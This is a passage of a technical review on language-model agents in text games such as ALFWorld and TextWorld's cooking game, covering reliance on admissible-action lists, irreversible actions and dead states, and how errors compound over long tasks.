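In the locked blue chest example, the list would include a command to unlock the chest only if the player held the key. An agent that had forgotten picking up the key could tell from the list that it had the key. In ALFWorld, `take bowl 1 from cabinet 4` appears exactly when the game's description shows the bowl there, so the agent does not need to read the description.

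Chen and Chen wrote a script called Patrol, which contains no language model, to show how little reading the game then requires. It visits shelves, cabinets and other places in a fixed order, starting with the kinds of place where the target was most often in the training games. At each stop it checks only whether the target is there. Once it finds the target, it runs a fixed routine, such as take, clean and place. Patrol won all 134 games in unfamiliar houses, in an average of 9.7 steps. A version that ignored the game's descriptions and read only the list also won all of them. ALFWorld's hand-coded expert, which has access to hidden facts, won 90.3%.

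Their evaluation method, LOOKOUT, changes the game to separate the two sources of information. In the blind test, the agent receives the true list but no descriptions. In the decoy test, the list includes a command to take the target at every place the agent visits, whether or not the target is there, so the list no longer reveals the target's location. In the slip test, each accepted command that handles an object has a 30% chance of failing, in which case the state stays the same and the game replies "Nothing happens." The table gives the share of the 134 games won. PPO, GRPO and GiGPO are reinforcement learning methods, and a dash means that Chen and Chen report no result.

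| Player | Normal | Blind | Decoy | Blind and decoy | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol, reading descriptions | 100% | – | 100% | – | 33.6% |
| Patrol, reading the list | 100% | – | 18.7% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, PPO | 50.7% | 25.4% | 42.5% | 9.7% | 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 60.5% | 18.7% | 49.3% | 6.7% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GiGPO | 79.1% | 52.2% | 61.2% | 25.4% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GiGPO | 91.8% | 74.6% | 83.6% | 23.9% | 87.3% |

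The strongest agent, in the last row, still won three quarters of its games without any descriptions. It also did well with the decoy list, so it could use either the descriptions or the list. Its success rate fell sharply only when it had neither. A high score in ALFWorld with the list therefore does not show that an agent keeps track of the world by reading the descriptions. An agent with that score might do much worse in a game without the list.

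### Do agents notice that a command failed?

Chen and Chen also tested directly whether agents use reports of failure. They took positions from games in which a command had just succeeded, replaced the report of success with "Nothing happens." and adjusted the list to match. They then measured

*R* = σ[π(*A* | *x*′) − π(*A* | *x*)]

Here *x* is the original prompt and *x*′ is the edited one. The edit changes whether the action *A* is correct, and π(*A* | *x*) is the probability that the agent chooses *A* when given *x*. σ is +1 if the edit should make *A* more likely and −1 if less likely. An agent that follows the edit completely scores 1, and one that ignores it scores 0. The strongest agent scored 0.03. Of the other five, only the one trained with GRPO scored at least 0.1, and its score was 0.30.

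In complete games under the slip test, Patrol's success rate fell to 33.6% because the script never checks whether a command succeeded. This is close to the 0.7³ ≈ 34% chance that three commands in a row all work. Adding a rule to repeat any command that returns "Nothing happens." brought the success rate back to 100% and added fewer than two steps per game.

The strongest language model repeated a failed command in only 13 of 403 cases. It still won 87.3% of its games, because the failure became apparent later, when the next command it needed was not admissible. This delay added 7.4 steps per episode. ALFWorld's 50-step limit leaves room for that, but a 20-step limit, as in the easy cooking games, would leave much less.

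The slip test is somewhat unfair to these agents. In the normal game, an admissible command always works and a rejected one fails again if nothing else has changed, so an agent should learn not to repeat a command after "Nothing happens." Chen and Chen acknowledge that agents may fail because slips never occur in training, and propose training an agent on the altered games to test this. They tested only models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to the much larger models now in use.

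Their finding could have the same cause as the seemingly opposite one of Dupty and colleagues, whose unpenalized agent kept repeating failed commands. In both cases, the agent may be ignoring the message "Nothing happens." and so continuing its routine when it should try again, or repeating a command when it should try something else.

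## Irreversible steps, dead states and the order of processing

Only commands that the game accepts can ruin a meal, but most accepted commands are harmless. Whether a command is dangerous depends on which states the player can still reach after it.

### Irreversible actions and dead states

A game can be drawn as a graph in which each state is a point and each accepted action is an arrow from one state to the next. Write *s* ⇝ *s*′ if the player can get from *s* to *s*′ by following zero or more arrows. With *T* for the transition function and *G* for the goal states, as before:

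- an action *a* is *irreversible* in *s* if there is no way back, that is, if *T*(*s*, *a*) ⇝ *s* does not hold;
- a state *s* is *dead* if *s* ⇝ *g* holds for no *g* in *G*;
- an action *a* is *ruinous* in *s* if *s* is not dead but *T*(*s*, *a*) is.

Opening a door is neither irreversible nor ruinous, because the player can close it again. Frying a pepper that the recipe says to grill is both irreversible and ruinous. Eating the finished meal is irreversible, but it wins the game. Frying an onion that the recipe doesn't mention is also irreversible, but it doesn't affect the outcome.

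Every ruinous action is irreversible. If the player could get back from *T*(*s*, *a*) to *s*, they could then reach the goal, so *T*(*s*, *a*) would not be dead. Not every irreversible action is ruinous, as the meal and the onion show. In Coin Collector, no action is ruinous because the player can retrace every move.

These definitions leave out the step budget. A player who has eight steps left but needs ten can no longer win, yet the state is not dead under these definitions. Counting the remaining steps as part of the state would make every action irreversible, because no action restores a used step.

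In principle, a program can find dead states by trying every possible sequence of commands. TextWorldExpress includes a tool that explores every sequence up to a chosen length. For a small tidying game with three rooms and two objects to put away, Jansen and Côté report that the tool produced 198,000 nodes at seven steps, 1.6 million at eight and 13.5 million at nine. At that rate of growth, 12 steps would give about 8 billion. Many of these nodes repeat the same state, for example after the player opens and closes a drawer, so a search that merged them would need far fewer. In a cooking game, a program can find dead states more quickly by checking whether any ingredient in the recipe is in a condition that no command can repair.

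### Announced and silent dead states

Zhang and colleagues define failure the same way, saying that an agent fails "when it cannot possibly reach goal state". A dead state is *announced* if the game ends when the player reaches it, and *silent* if the game keeps accepting commands even though none of them can lead to a win.

In ScienceWorld, an irreversible mistake can either end the attempt or leave the player in a game that can no longer be won. One task is to find out whether a metal fork conducts electricity, then put it in a blue box if it does and a green box if it doesn't. Choosing the wrong box ends the attempt. In a paint-mixing task, a player who pours the only blue paint into yellow can no longer make violet, but the game continues.

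Andrew Plotkin, who writes text adventures, proposed a scale in 1996 for how cruel a game is to a player who gets stuck:

- *Merciful*: the player can't get stuck.
- *Polite*: the player can get stuck or die, but it is immediately obvious.
- *Tough*: the player can get stuck, but can tell beforehand that an action is irrevocable.
- *Nasty*: the player can tell only after taking the action.
- *Cruel*: the player can't tell even then.

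By this scale, Coin Collector is merciful and Cooking World is polite. Infocom's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* is a well-known example of a cruel game. Leaving Earth seems like progress, but it is fatal if the player hasn't fed a sandwich to a dog. The player can go on for hours before the dog swallows their space fleet.

Partial observability makes silent dead states hard to detect. The agent can be certain that it has lost only if every state that fits its history is dead. Suppose a cooking game continued after a wrong cut, and a player sliced the only potato in sight when the recipe called for a diced one. The game would still be winnable if an unopened cupboard held another potato. The kitchen would look the same either way, so the player would have to search the house to find out. A player who had forgotten the recipe would have no reason to search, because "You slice the potato"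 sounds like a success.

A wrong cut in Cooking World ends the game at once, so the direct agent in the PDDLEGO experiment had to foresee dead states but didn't have to recognize when it was in one.

### The cooking rules

TextWorld's *The Cooking Game* documents the original version, which has separate settings for whether the ingredients need cutting or heating and whether doors and containers start closed.

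In TextWorld's cooking game, a player with a knife can chop, slice or dice an ingredient. The stove fries, the oven roasts and the barbecue grills. For each ingredient in the recipe, the game's code specifies at most one cut and at most one kind of heating. It also lists the conditions that lose the game for that ingredient, such as the potato being sliced when the recipe calls for dicing. If an ingredient should stay raw, all three kinds of heating are on its list. Foods outside the recipe have no such list, so the player can do anything to them without losing.

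Heating an ingredient twice can also ruin it. *LeDeepChef* (Adolphs and Hofmann, 2019) describes a game from a Microsoft competition in which frying an already fried pepper would burn it and lose the game. An agent that overlooks the success of a `cook` command and repeats it can therefore lose, whereas repeating a rejected command only wastes a step.

The table lists the distinct errors and their results in both versions of the game. "Not documented" means the published descriptions of TextWorldExpress don't cover the case.

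| Error | Example | TextWorld | TextWorldExpress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cut | Slicing a carrot that should be chopped | Loses | Loses |
| Wrong appliance | Frying a pepper that should be grilled | Loses | Loses |
| Unwanted processing | Dicing a pepper that should stay whole | Loses | Not documented |
| Second heating | Frying a fried pepper | Loses | Not documented |
| Eating an ingredient | Eating the apple before preparing the meal | Loses | Not documented |
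| Wrong order | Roasting a potato, then chopping it | No penalty | Disputed |
| Preparing the meal too early | `prepare meal` with a raw potato that needs frying | Rejected | Rejected |

Trying to prepare the meal too early only wastes a step, because the command fails unless the player is in the kitchen and holds every ingredient in the right condition. Burning the meal also loses the game. The player wins by eating it, which ends the game. According to Microsoft's *First TextWorld Problems, the competition*, an attempt in the competition could also end by using up its budget of 100 commands.

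Irreversible steps make experimenting less useful. In *Asking for Knowledge*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) built cooking games in which the agent could ask an information source about the game. If the ingredients didn't need cutting, the agent could win without asking anything, by searching everywhere and picking up every object it could carry. If they did, a wrong cut ended the game, so an agent that didn't ask for the recipe could do no better than chance.

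### A two-ingredient recipe

The sample game that Jansen and Côté print has a recipe with two ingredients. The player must dice and fry a purple potato, roast a yellow bell pepper, then prepare and eat the meal. The table shows which of the 12 commands in their solution a player can reverse.

| Step | Command | Can the player retrace it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read cookbook` | Nothing to retrace |
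| 2 | `open cutlery drawer` | Yes, by closing it |
| 3 | `take knife` | Yes, by putting it back |
| 4 | `move south` | Yes, by moving north |
| 5 | `take purple potato` | Yes, by putting it back |
| 6 | `take yellow bell pepper` | Yes, by putting it back |
| 7 | `move north` | Yes, by moving south |
| 8 | `dice purple potato` | No |
| 9 | `cook purple potato in stove` | No |
| 10 | `cook yellow bell pepper with the oven` | No |
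| 11 | `prepare meal` | No |
| 12 | `eat meal` | No, and the game is won |

The first seven steps only gather information and objects, so a mistake there only wastes time. After step 7, the player stands in the kitchen with a knife, a potato, a pepper, a stove and an oven. They can cut each ingredient in three ways and heat it in two, which makes ten processing commands. The recipe requires three of them. Under TextWorld's rules, the player would lose the game immediately by using any of the other seven. An admissible-action list would include all ten.

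### Whether the order of cutting and heating matters

Zhang and colleagues count roasting an ingredient before chopping it as a fatal mistake, even though their domain file allows it and the direct agent's prompt includes no required order.

In the original TextWorld game, it does not matter whether the player cuts or heats an ingredient first. The conditions for losing depend only on the state of the food, such as whether it is fried or sliced, and not on the order of the commands that produced it. The code also generates a solution for each game that heats all the ingredients before cutting them, and this solution would fail if heating first lost the game. The idea that order matters may have come from the printed recipe, which lists the cut before the heating for each ingredient.

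Zhang and colleagues used TextWorldExpress, however, and it is unclear whether that version enforces the order of processing. Jansen and Côté write that recipes require agents to "first use a knife" and then a heating appliance, which could be a rule or just a description of the usual sequence. They also write that the player can prepare the meal once all ingredients "are prepared according to the recipe", which fits both readings. The simulator can penalize doing things in the wrong order, because in another of its games, Sorting, the player must place objects in a box from the smallest quantity to the largest, and one mistake ends the game.

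The PDDLEGO results are weak evidence that order doesn't matter. The solver was free to heat before cutting, yet PDDL-edit with GPT-4 Turbo won 49 of the 50 easy games. If order mattered, the solver must have put the cut first almost every time a recipe required both. That could happen if it always broke ties in the same way, so the wins don't rule out an order rule. TextWorldExpress most likely copies the original and has no order rule. To settle the question, someone would only have to heat an ingredient in a single game, then cut it correctly, and see whether the simulator reports a failure.

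If the order of cutting and heating has no effect, the direct agent can make fewer kinds of irreversible mistake, and its habit of heating food before cutting it can't explain its losses. Processing food before reading the recipe would still be ruinous in both versions of the game, because the agent would have to guess. If an ingredient needs one of three cuts and one of three kinds of heating, all equally likely, a guess would be right one time in nine. For two such ingredients, it would be right one time in 81.

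### When the likely next step is wrong

An agent can also read the recipe and then lose track of it. In the hard game that Zhang and colleagues print, the player's first command is to examine the cookbook. The recipe calls for sliced cheese, a diced apple and a potato that is chopped and then grilled. The player doesn't cut anything until the 27th command and doesn't heat the potato until the 33rd.

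After chopping the potato in the pantry, the player walks back into the kitchen, which has a stove and an oven. The recipe calls for grilling, and the barbecue is two rooms away in the backyard, so the correct next command is `move west`, which looks unrelated to cooking. Frying the potato in the kitchen would be a natural mistake, since the game would accept the command and nothing in the room's description shows that it is wrong.

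The recent text mentions a chopped potato and a stove. In ordinary writing that potato often ends up fried, so a language model may well predict the command to fry it. The only evidence against frying is one phrase in the recipe, about 30 turns back. A capable model can use that phrase, but it has to give the phrase more weight than everything that makes frying likely. If the model's memory were limited to the last 16 observations, as in the tests by Paglieri and colleagues, the recipe would no longer be in the prompt. The agent could use a step to read the cookbook again, but it would have to detect the need to do so.

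General knowledge about food is little help, because TextWorld picks each ingredient's preparation at random from those it allows for that food. Its test games also include familiar foods with preparations that never appeared in the training games, so an agent that has learned to fry potatoes will sometimes have to roast them.

Following the recipe exactly can also be a mistake. If the heating setting is off, ingredients that need heating start out heated, but the recipe still lists the step. The cutting setting works the same way. In Adolphs and Hofmann's example, the recipe calls for slicing and frying a red hot pepper, but the pepper on the counter is already sliced and fried. An agent that fried it again would lose. The correct move is to pick it up and prepare the meal. Adolphs and Hofmann therefore trained a separate model to compare the recipe with the player's inventory and work out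 which steps remained.

### Correcting wrong beliefs about tools

An agent may remember the recipe and still be wrong about how the game works. In *Experience-Based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) built XENON, an agent that uses experience to correct such mistaken beliefs. They designed it for Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and making things from them, but also tested it in TextWorld's cooking game.

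In this test, the cookbook gave steps such as "fry the pepper", but the game had no `fry` command. The agent had to work out that frying meant using `cook` with the stove. It chose from nine commands and six possible tools, including the fridge and the table. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, guessed the tool for each cookbook step before the game began and then proposed a command at each turn.

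XENON keeps the model's beliefs in an external record, and an ordinary program revises them:

1. For each action and item, the program counts successes *S* and failures *F*.
2. It rules out an action once *F* ≥ *S* + 2, so two failures without a success are enough. The model no longer sees that action among its options.
3. If an action has worked before, the program reuses it without asking the model.
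4. If the program has ruled out every action, it concludes that the mistake lies in the assumed requirement, which in the cooking game is the tool. It changes the requirement and resets the counts.

Lee and colleagues compared XENON with two other agents that used the same model, running each for three sets of 100 episodes of up to 50 steps. An agent that never revised its initial predictions about tools won 9% of episodes. One that showed the model its failures and asked it to correct its predictions won 75%, and XENON won 100%. The model's initial predictions therefore usually contained an error, and showing it a failure did not always lead it to correct them. In a Minecraft example, the model wrongly predicted that an iron nugget requires iron ore and a crafting table, then gave the same answer after being shown that this had failed.

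XENON's perfect score is weak evidence about how it handles irreversible mistakes. XENON learns by trying actions that fail, and its options included eating, slicing and dicing. Under TextWorld's usual rules, trying these on the wrong ingredient would end the game, yet XENON won all 300 episodes. Either it avoided every such mistake, or these mistakes did not count as losses in this setup, or it had finished learning before the counted episodes. Lee and colleagues do not say which. They also gave the agents all the ingredients and tools at the start, so the agents did not need a long search between reading the recipe and using it.

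Wrong beliefs about appliances probably explain little of the direct agent's collapse in the PDDLEGO experiment, because its prompt stated what each appliance does. They matter more for agents that aren't given this information.

### How far an agent can undo an action

Outside games, many actions are harder to undo than opening a door but less permanent than ruining a potato. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts the actions of language model agents into four classes by how far they can be undone. The paper deals with users who change their request while the agent is working, but a player who rereads the recipe and finds a mistake faces a similar problem. The cooking examples in the table apply these classes to Cooking World.

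| Class | Meaning | Example from Zhai and colleagues | Cooking example | Cost of a change of plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Leaves the world unchanged | Reading a file | Reading the cookbook | None |
| Reversible | Another action undoes it exactly | Creating a file, which the agent can delete | Opening the fridge | Usually small |
| Compensable | Nothing undoes it exactly, but a further action makes the result acceptable | Sending an email, then a correction | Slicing a potato in a game that supplies a replacement | Always above zero |
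| Irreversible | No remedy exists, or it costs too much | Deleting unique data without a backup | Slicing the only potato | The new request can't be fully met |

Zhai and colleagues use "irreversible" more narrowly than the definition by reachability does. Sending an email is irreversible in the graph because the agent can't unsend it, but they call it compensable because a correction may be good enough. Their classification depends on what the user will accept and on the situation. For example, the same cut is compensable if there is another potato and irreversible if there isn't.

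The paper describes idempotent actions as leaving the world unchanged, but its formal definition requires only that doing an action twice have the same effect as doing it once. Switching on an oven meets that definition if a second attempt does nothing, even though the first attempt changes the world. The paper's argument depends on the stricter description.

Zhai and colleagues also define a *reversibility ratio* ρ, the share of an agent's available tools that are idempotent or reversible. We can roughly compare the two games in the PDDLEGO experiment by treating each type of command as a tool. Coin Collector uses only general commands such as moving, opening and taking, all of which are idempotent or reversible, so ρ = 1. Cooking World has 15 types of command. Six of them (cooking, chopping, slicing, dicing, eating and preparing the meal) are neither idempotent nor reversible, so ρ = 9/15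 = 0.6.

From this ratio they infer that an agent taking *n* actions should expect at least (1 − ρ)*n* whose effects it can't undo without a penalty. For the 12-command solution, this gives 4.8, and the actual number is 5. For the 37-command game, it gives 14.8, but the player issued only 6 such commands. The inference fails because ρ depends only on which tools are available, not on how often the agent uses each one. A long search adds many harmless commands without adding any cuts.

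The main conclusion of Zhai and colleagues is that a better planner cannot make a completed action easier to undo. This holds when the request changes unforeseeably. In Cooking World the recipe never changes, so a better planner can avoid making the wrong cut. Zhai and colleagues also recommend postponing irreversible steps, and the winning player in the 37-command game did so, finding the barbecue and picking up every ingredient before it made its first cut.

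## How errors compound over a game

An agent that rarely makes mistakes can still lose most of its long games, because every step is another opportunity to make one. Its chance of winning falls as games get longer, at a rate that depends on how many of its mistakes lead to a dead state, where it can no longer win, and on whether one mistake makes another more likely.

### When every error is fatal

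Suppose an agent chooses a wrong command with probability *e* at every step, regardless of what happened before, and any wrong command loses the game. To win a game of *n* steps, it has to get every step right:

P(win) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If the agent chose wrongly on 2% of its moves, it would win a 44-move cooking game with probability 0.98⁴⁴ ≈ 41%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this formula to find the longest task that a model can complete with probability *s*:

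*n* = ln *s* / ln(1 − *e*)

An agent with a 2% error rate has an even chance of winning a game of about 34 steps, and at a 1% error rate this rises to about 69 steps. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of game the agent can manage, so when accuracy is already high, a small improvement makes much longer games manageable.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to time instead of steps, measuring a task's length by how long it takes a person. If an agent's chance of failing is the same in every minute, doubling the length of the task squares the probability of success. An agent that completes 70% of one-hour tasks would then complete 49% of two-hour tasks.

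### When only some errors are fatal

In a cooking game, most errors aren't fatal. Walking into the wrong room costs a couple of turns, whereas cutting the potato the wrong way loses the game. If an error is fatal at only *k* of the *n* steps, and the agent corrects all its other errors and has unlimited turns, then

P(win) = (1 − *e*)ᵏ

If an error is fatal on six of the 44 moves, the agent wins with probability 0.98⁶ ≈ 89%. The length of the game no longer affects this probability. Adding 44 harmless moves would leave it at 89%, while adding six more moves where an error is fatal would lower it to 78%.

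*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) makes a similar argument about the tokens in a model's output. It cites a measurement in which about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text were "key". A model's performance on tasks was closely related to how well it predicted those tokens and hardly related to how well it predicted the rest. Long outputs may therefore be less fragile than a calculation that treats every token as critical would suggest.

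Recoverable errors still use up turns. Let *X* be the number of recoverable errors, *c* the number of turns that each one costs and *H* the step budget. The agent finishes in time if *n* + *cX* ≤ *H*, so

P(win) = (1 − *e*)ᵏ · P(*X* ≤ (*H* − *n*)/*c*)

If the agent tries each of the *n* − *k* recoverable steps until it succeeds, *X* follows a negative binomial distribution, which gives the number of failures before a fixed number of successes. The table applies this to the 44-move game. The last column assumes a limit of 50 steps. Each recoverable error uses two steps, one for the wrong move and one for undoing it, so the agent can make at most three such errors and still finish.

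| Error rate per step | Every error fatal | Six fatal steps, no limit | Six fatal steps, 50-step budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 41% | 89% | 88% |
| 5% | 10% | 74% | 63% |
| 10% | 1% | 53% | 21% |

For a careful agent, the number of irreversible steps matters much more than the length of the game, and the budget hardly matters. Length is important for a careless agent because a longer game gives it more chances to waste turns.

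The model also gives another reason to doubt that independent errors caused the PDDLEGO result. Even if every error in an easy game of about 12 commands were fatal, the agent would have to make errors on about 24% of its commands to win only 4% of the time.

### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

A mistake can do further harm by taking the agent into a situation it never learned to handle. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analyzed this problem for programs that learn by copying an expert, which might be a person or a stronger program. The learner is trained on recordings of the expert's choices to form a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The *horizon* *T* is the number of steps in the task.

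Let ε be the learner's average error rate, the probability that it chooses differently from the expert, measured in the situations that the expert gets into. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a wrong action and 0 for a right one. Write *J*(π) for the expected total cost of the learner's policy and *J*(π\*) for the expert's. Then

*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + *T*²ε

One factor of *T* appears because the learner has *T* chances to leave the expert's path. The other appears because, once it has left, it may face situations the recordings never covered and, in the worst case, get every remaining step wrong. For 44 steps and an error rate of 2%, the bound is about 39 wrong steps, compared with an expected 0.9 if mistakes had no effect on later situations.

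The bound is a worst case, but Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some problems do produce quadratic growth. They also give a second bound for a learner whose error rate is ε in the situations that it gets into itself:

*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + *uT*ε

*u* is the most one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover at a cost of 2, the extra cost in the 44-step example is at most 1.8, and this limit grows in proportion to *T*. If the wrong action is irreversible, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the limit again grows with the square of *T*.

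Ross and colleagues proposed *DAgger* (dataset aggregation) to get a low error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches. The learner acts, the expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action, and the learner trains again on all the labels collected so far. DAgger outperformed earlier methods in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros. In a cooking game, it could teach an agent how to return from the wrong room, but it could not teach the agent to restore a potato it has already ruined, because no action can do that.

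The square also depends on how the task is scored. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) uses a version of the first bound in which the lost reward is at most proportional to *RT*ε, where *R* is the largest total reward. If every step earns up to one point, *R* equals *T* and the square appears. If the only reward is one point for winning, *R* is 1 and the bound grows only in proportion to *T*. The quadratic result is therefore about the number of bad steps, and doesn't mean that the chance of losing a cooking game grows with the square of its length.

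### Whether the bounds apply to a language model

The bounds apply most directly to a language model that has learned to play from recordings of expert games. They don't apply to GPT-4 Turbo in the PDDLEGO experiment, because Zhang and colleagues gave it instructions but no expert games to copy. A model used this way can still meet unfamiliar situations, but ε can't be calculated without an expert to compare it with.

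A direct agent can face an unfamiliar situation even after the game has returned to a familiar state. If the agent opens the wrong cupboard and closes it again, the state is the same as before, but the history that the model reads still contains the detour. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) make this point about agents that fix software bugs. They trained smaller models on transcripts from stronger ones and found that the smaller models' transcripts drifted further from the stronger models' as a task went on. They then let the smaller model start each task and switched to the stronger one at a random turn, so that the training data included the smaller model's own mistakes. Compared with ordinary imitation, this raised the success rate on a standard set of software bugs by a relative 13–14%.

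In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) got a similar benefit by letting the two models take turns within a task. The share of the same kind of bug that their method fixed was 3.6 to 3.9 percentage points higher than for the best alternative they trained. Reinforcement learning also exposes a model to the results of its own actions, so the first bound doesn't apply to such a model either.

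Imitation can avoid quadratic growth even without such corrections. Foster and colleagues studied *log loss*, the usual training objective for language models, which penalizes a model for giving the expert's action a low probability. They assume that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that the model can represent the expert's policy exactly, and that it uses one set of parameters for all steps. For a given number of recordings, the gap between the expert's total reward and the model's then grows at most in proportion to the horizon. If the total reward has a fixed limit, the gap need not grow with the horizon at all. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitators did no worse on longer tasks.

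A real language model may not be able to exactly represent the expert it imitates. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the model cannot do this, the guarantee for next-token prediction gets worse as sequences get longer. Whether errors compound in imitation training therefore depends on how closely the model can match the expert, which is hard to check when the model is large and the expert is a human player.

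### Errors in the history

The simple formulas assume that the error rate stays the same throughout a game. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with a task so easy that errors could not come from poor planning or missing knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned each of 100 common five-letter words a number from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with the new total, without reasoning first.

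All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. The researchers also measured accuracy on individual turns, counting a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. This accuracy fell as the task went on, so the models were making new mistakes more often as well as carrying earlier ones forward.

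Models could look up numbers or add them, either task alone, almost perfectly when they had no total to maintain. Their errors came from keeping track of a changing state, which a direct agent in a text game also has to do.

The decline might have happened because the models struggled with the growing length of the history, or because errors in the history led to more errors. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with answers that contained a chosen proportion of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. The length of the history stayed the same, so any difference in accuracy had to come from its content.

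Both explanations were right. When the history contained no errors, accuracy was still lower on turn 100 than on turn 1, although larger models declined less, and models with more than 200 billion parameters remained almost perfect. As the share of errors in the history rose, accuracy fell further, even for the largest models that did not reason first. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They suggest that it happens because language models learn to continue text in the most likely way, and a transcript full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake.

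Reasoning removed the effect in models trained to reason. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were equally accurate on turn 100 whether the earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. One is that reinforcement learning trained the models to produce correct results rather than likely continuations. The other is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models reason from scratch each time. The models' reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers.

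Telling Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not stop them from self-conditioning, although the researchers had to write artificial reasoning for the earlier turns, which may have affected the result. Asking models to check their previous total had mixed results, partly because the checks filled up the available context. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped. This suits a running total, where the last answer contains everything the model needs, but in a cooking game it could remove the recipe from the model's context.

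Reasoning also let models do much more in one turn. When the researchers asked for the sum of many words in a single turn, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably handle more than six without reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons, handled more than 100, and OpenAI's GPT-5 handled 2,176. The direct agents that failed in 2024 were more like the models that answered without reasoning, so self-conditioning more plausibly explains their failures than those of recent reasoning models.

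The evidence for self-conditioning is weaker in text games. Sinha and colleagues read annotated transcripts of failed agents and looked for agents that kept repeating an earlier mistake until they failed. They estimate that about 48% of the ALFWorld failures were similar to self-conditioning, compared with 33% in a simulated online shop and 20% in a test of general assistants. They acknowledge that judging individual steps in these tasks is subjective. Repetition can also have other causes, since an agent that misunderstands how ALFWorld names its objects will keep failing whether or not its earlier failures are in its history.

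In Cooking World, a fatal mistake ends the game, so self-conditioning can affect the outcome only through the harmless errors that come before it. Suppose a string of rejected commands raised the agent's error rate from 2% to 10% by the time it began to cut and cook. By the table above, its chance of getting all six potentially fatal steps right would fall from 89% to 53%, even though the rejected commands did no damage themselves. An experiment could test this by adding harmless errors to the history just before a cut, without changing the state of the game, and comparing how often the agent cut correctly with and without them.

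### The step after a mistake

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, examined whether errors depend on one another in more realistic work. Their data include 565 attempts to fix software bugs and 1,851 attempts at tasks in a computer terminal, which they call computer use. They count a step as wrong if the agent commits to a decision that was mistaken given the evidence it had at the time and that leads away from a solution. The table shows how often the next step was wrong.

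| Tasks | After a correct step | After a wrong step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% | 13.7 |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% | 10.9 |

If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, the two percentages in each row would be about the same. The gap is too large for both to be true, but it doesn't prove that one error causes the next. Some tasks are harder than others, and errors would cluster in the harder ones even if no error affected later steps.

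Differences in difficulty between runs could produce the observed figures even if no error caused another. Suppose that in 12% of software runs the agent got each step wrong with probability 40.4%, independently of earlier steps, and that in the other 88% it made no errors. A wrong step could then come only from a difficult run, so the next step would be wrong 40.4% of the time. A correct step would usually come from an easy run, and the next step would be wrong 3.0% of the time. Both percentages match the observed ones. The same calculation works for computer use if 19% of runs are difficult. Real tasks don't divide so neatly, but the percentages alone don't show whether errors cause later errors or some runs are harder than others.

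The definition of an error may also produce streaks of errors. An agent that decides to repair the wrong file might spend five steps editing it, and all five could count as errors even though the agent made only one bad decision. The first error leads to the others by committing the agent to a bad plan, and the agent has not necessarily become less accurate.

Rahman and colleagues have some evidence that earlier errors cause later ones. They asked language models to read the transcripts and classify each mistake as new or caused by an earlier one. New mistakes made up 58% of the total in the first third of a run and 39% in the last third. Among faulty actions, a group that includes invalid and repeated commands, only 35% were new, so rejected commands may often result from an earlier misunderstanding. These classifications depend on a model's judgment about causes, and two judge models agreed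 only moderately well.

In about 43% of failed runs, the failure built up gradually, with no single decisive mistake. The experiment by Sinha and colleagues remains the better evidence that earlier errors cause later ones, because they changed the errors in the history and held the task constant. But their task was adding up numbers, which is much simpler than fixing software or cooking a meal.

### Independent errors as a baseline

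Success rates for tasks of different lengths cannot settle the question either. In 2026, Ord abandoned the idea of a constant failure rate and concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the data don't support this conclusion, because differences between tasks can produce the same success rates.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of error at each step in half of all games and a 20% chance in the other half, and every error is fatal. At the first step, the average error rate is 10.5%. After ten steps, the agent has lost most of the hard games, so most of those still in progress are easy, and the average has fallen to 3%. The error rate within each game stays constant, but the falling average makes the agent appear to improve during a game. The average could fall even if the agent were getting worse within each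 game.

Zhao therefore compared the same steps in shorter and longer versions of a task. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, accuracy on the shared first steps was lower when the task required twice as many steps. The largest part of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists the models had to read, not from the extra steps. A long game could similarly be harder from the start if its opening instructions contained a longer recipe or more rules. Then *e* would depend on *n*, and a formula that used the error rate from short games would overestimate success in long ones.

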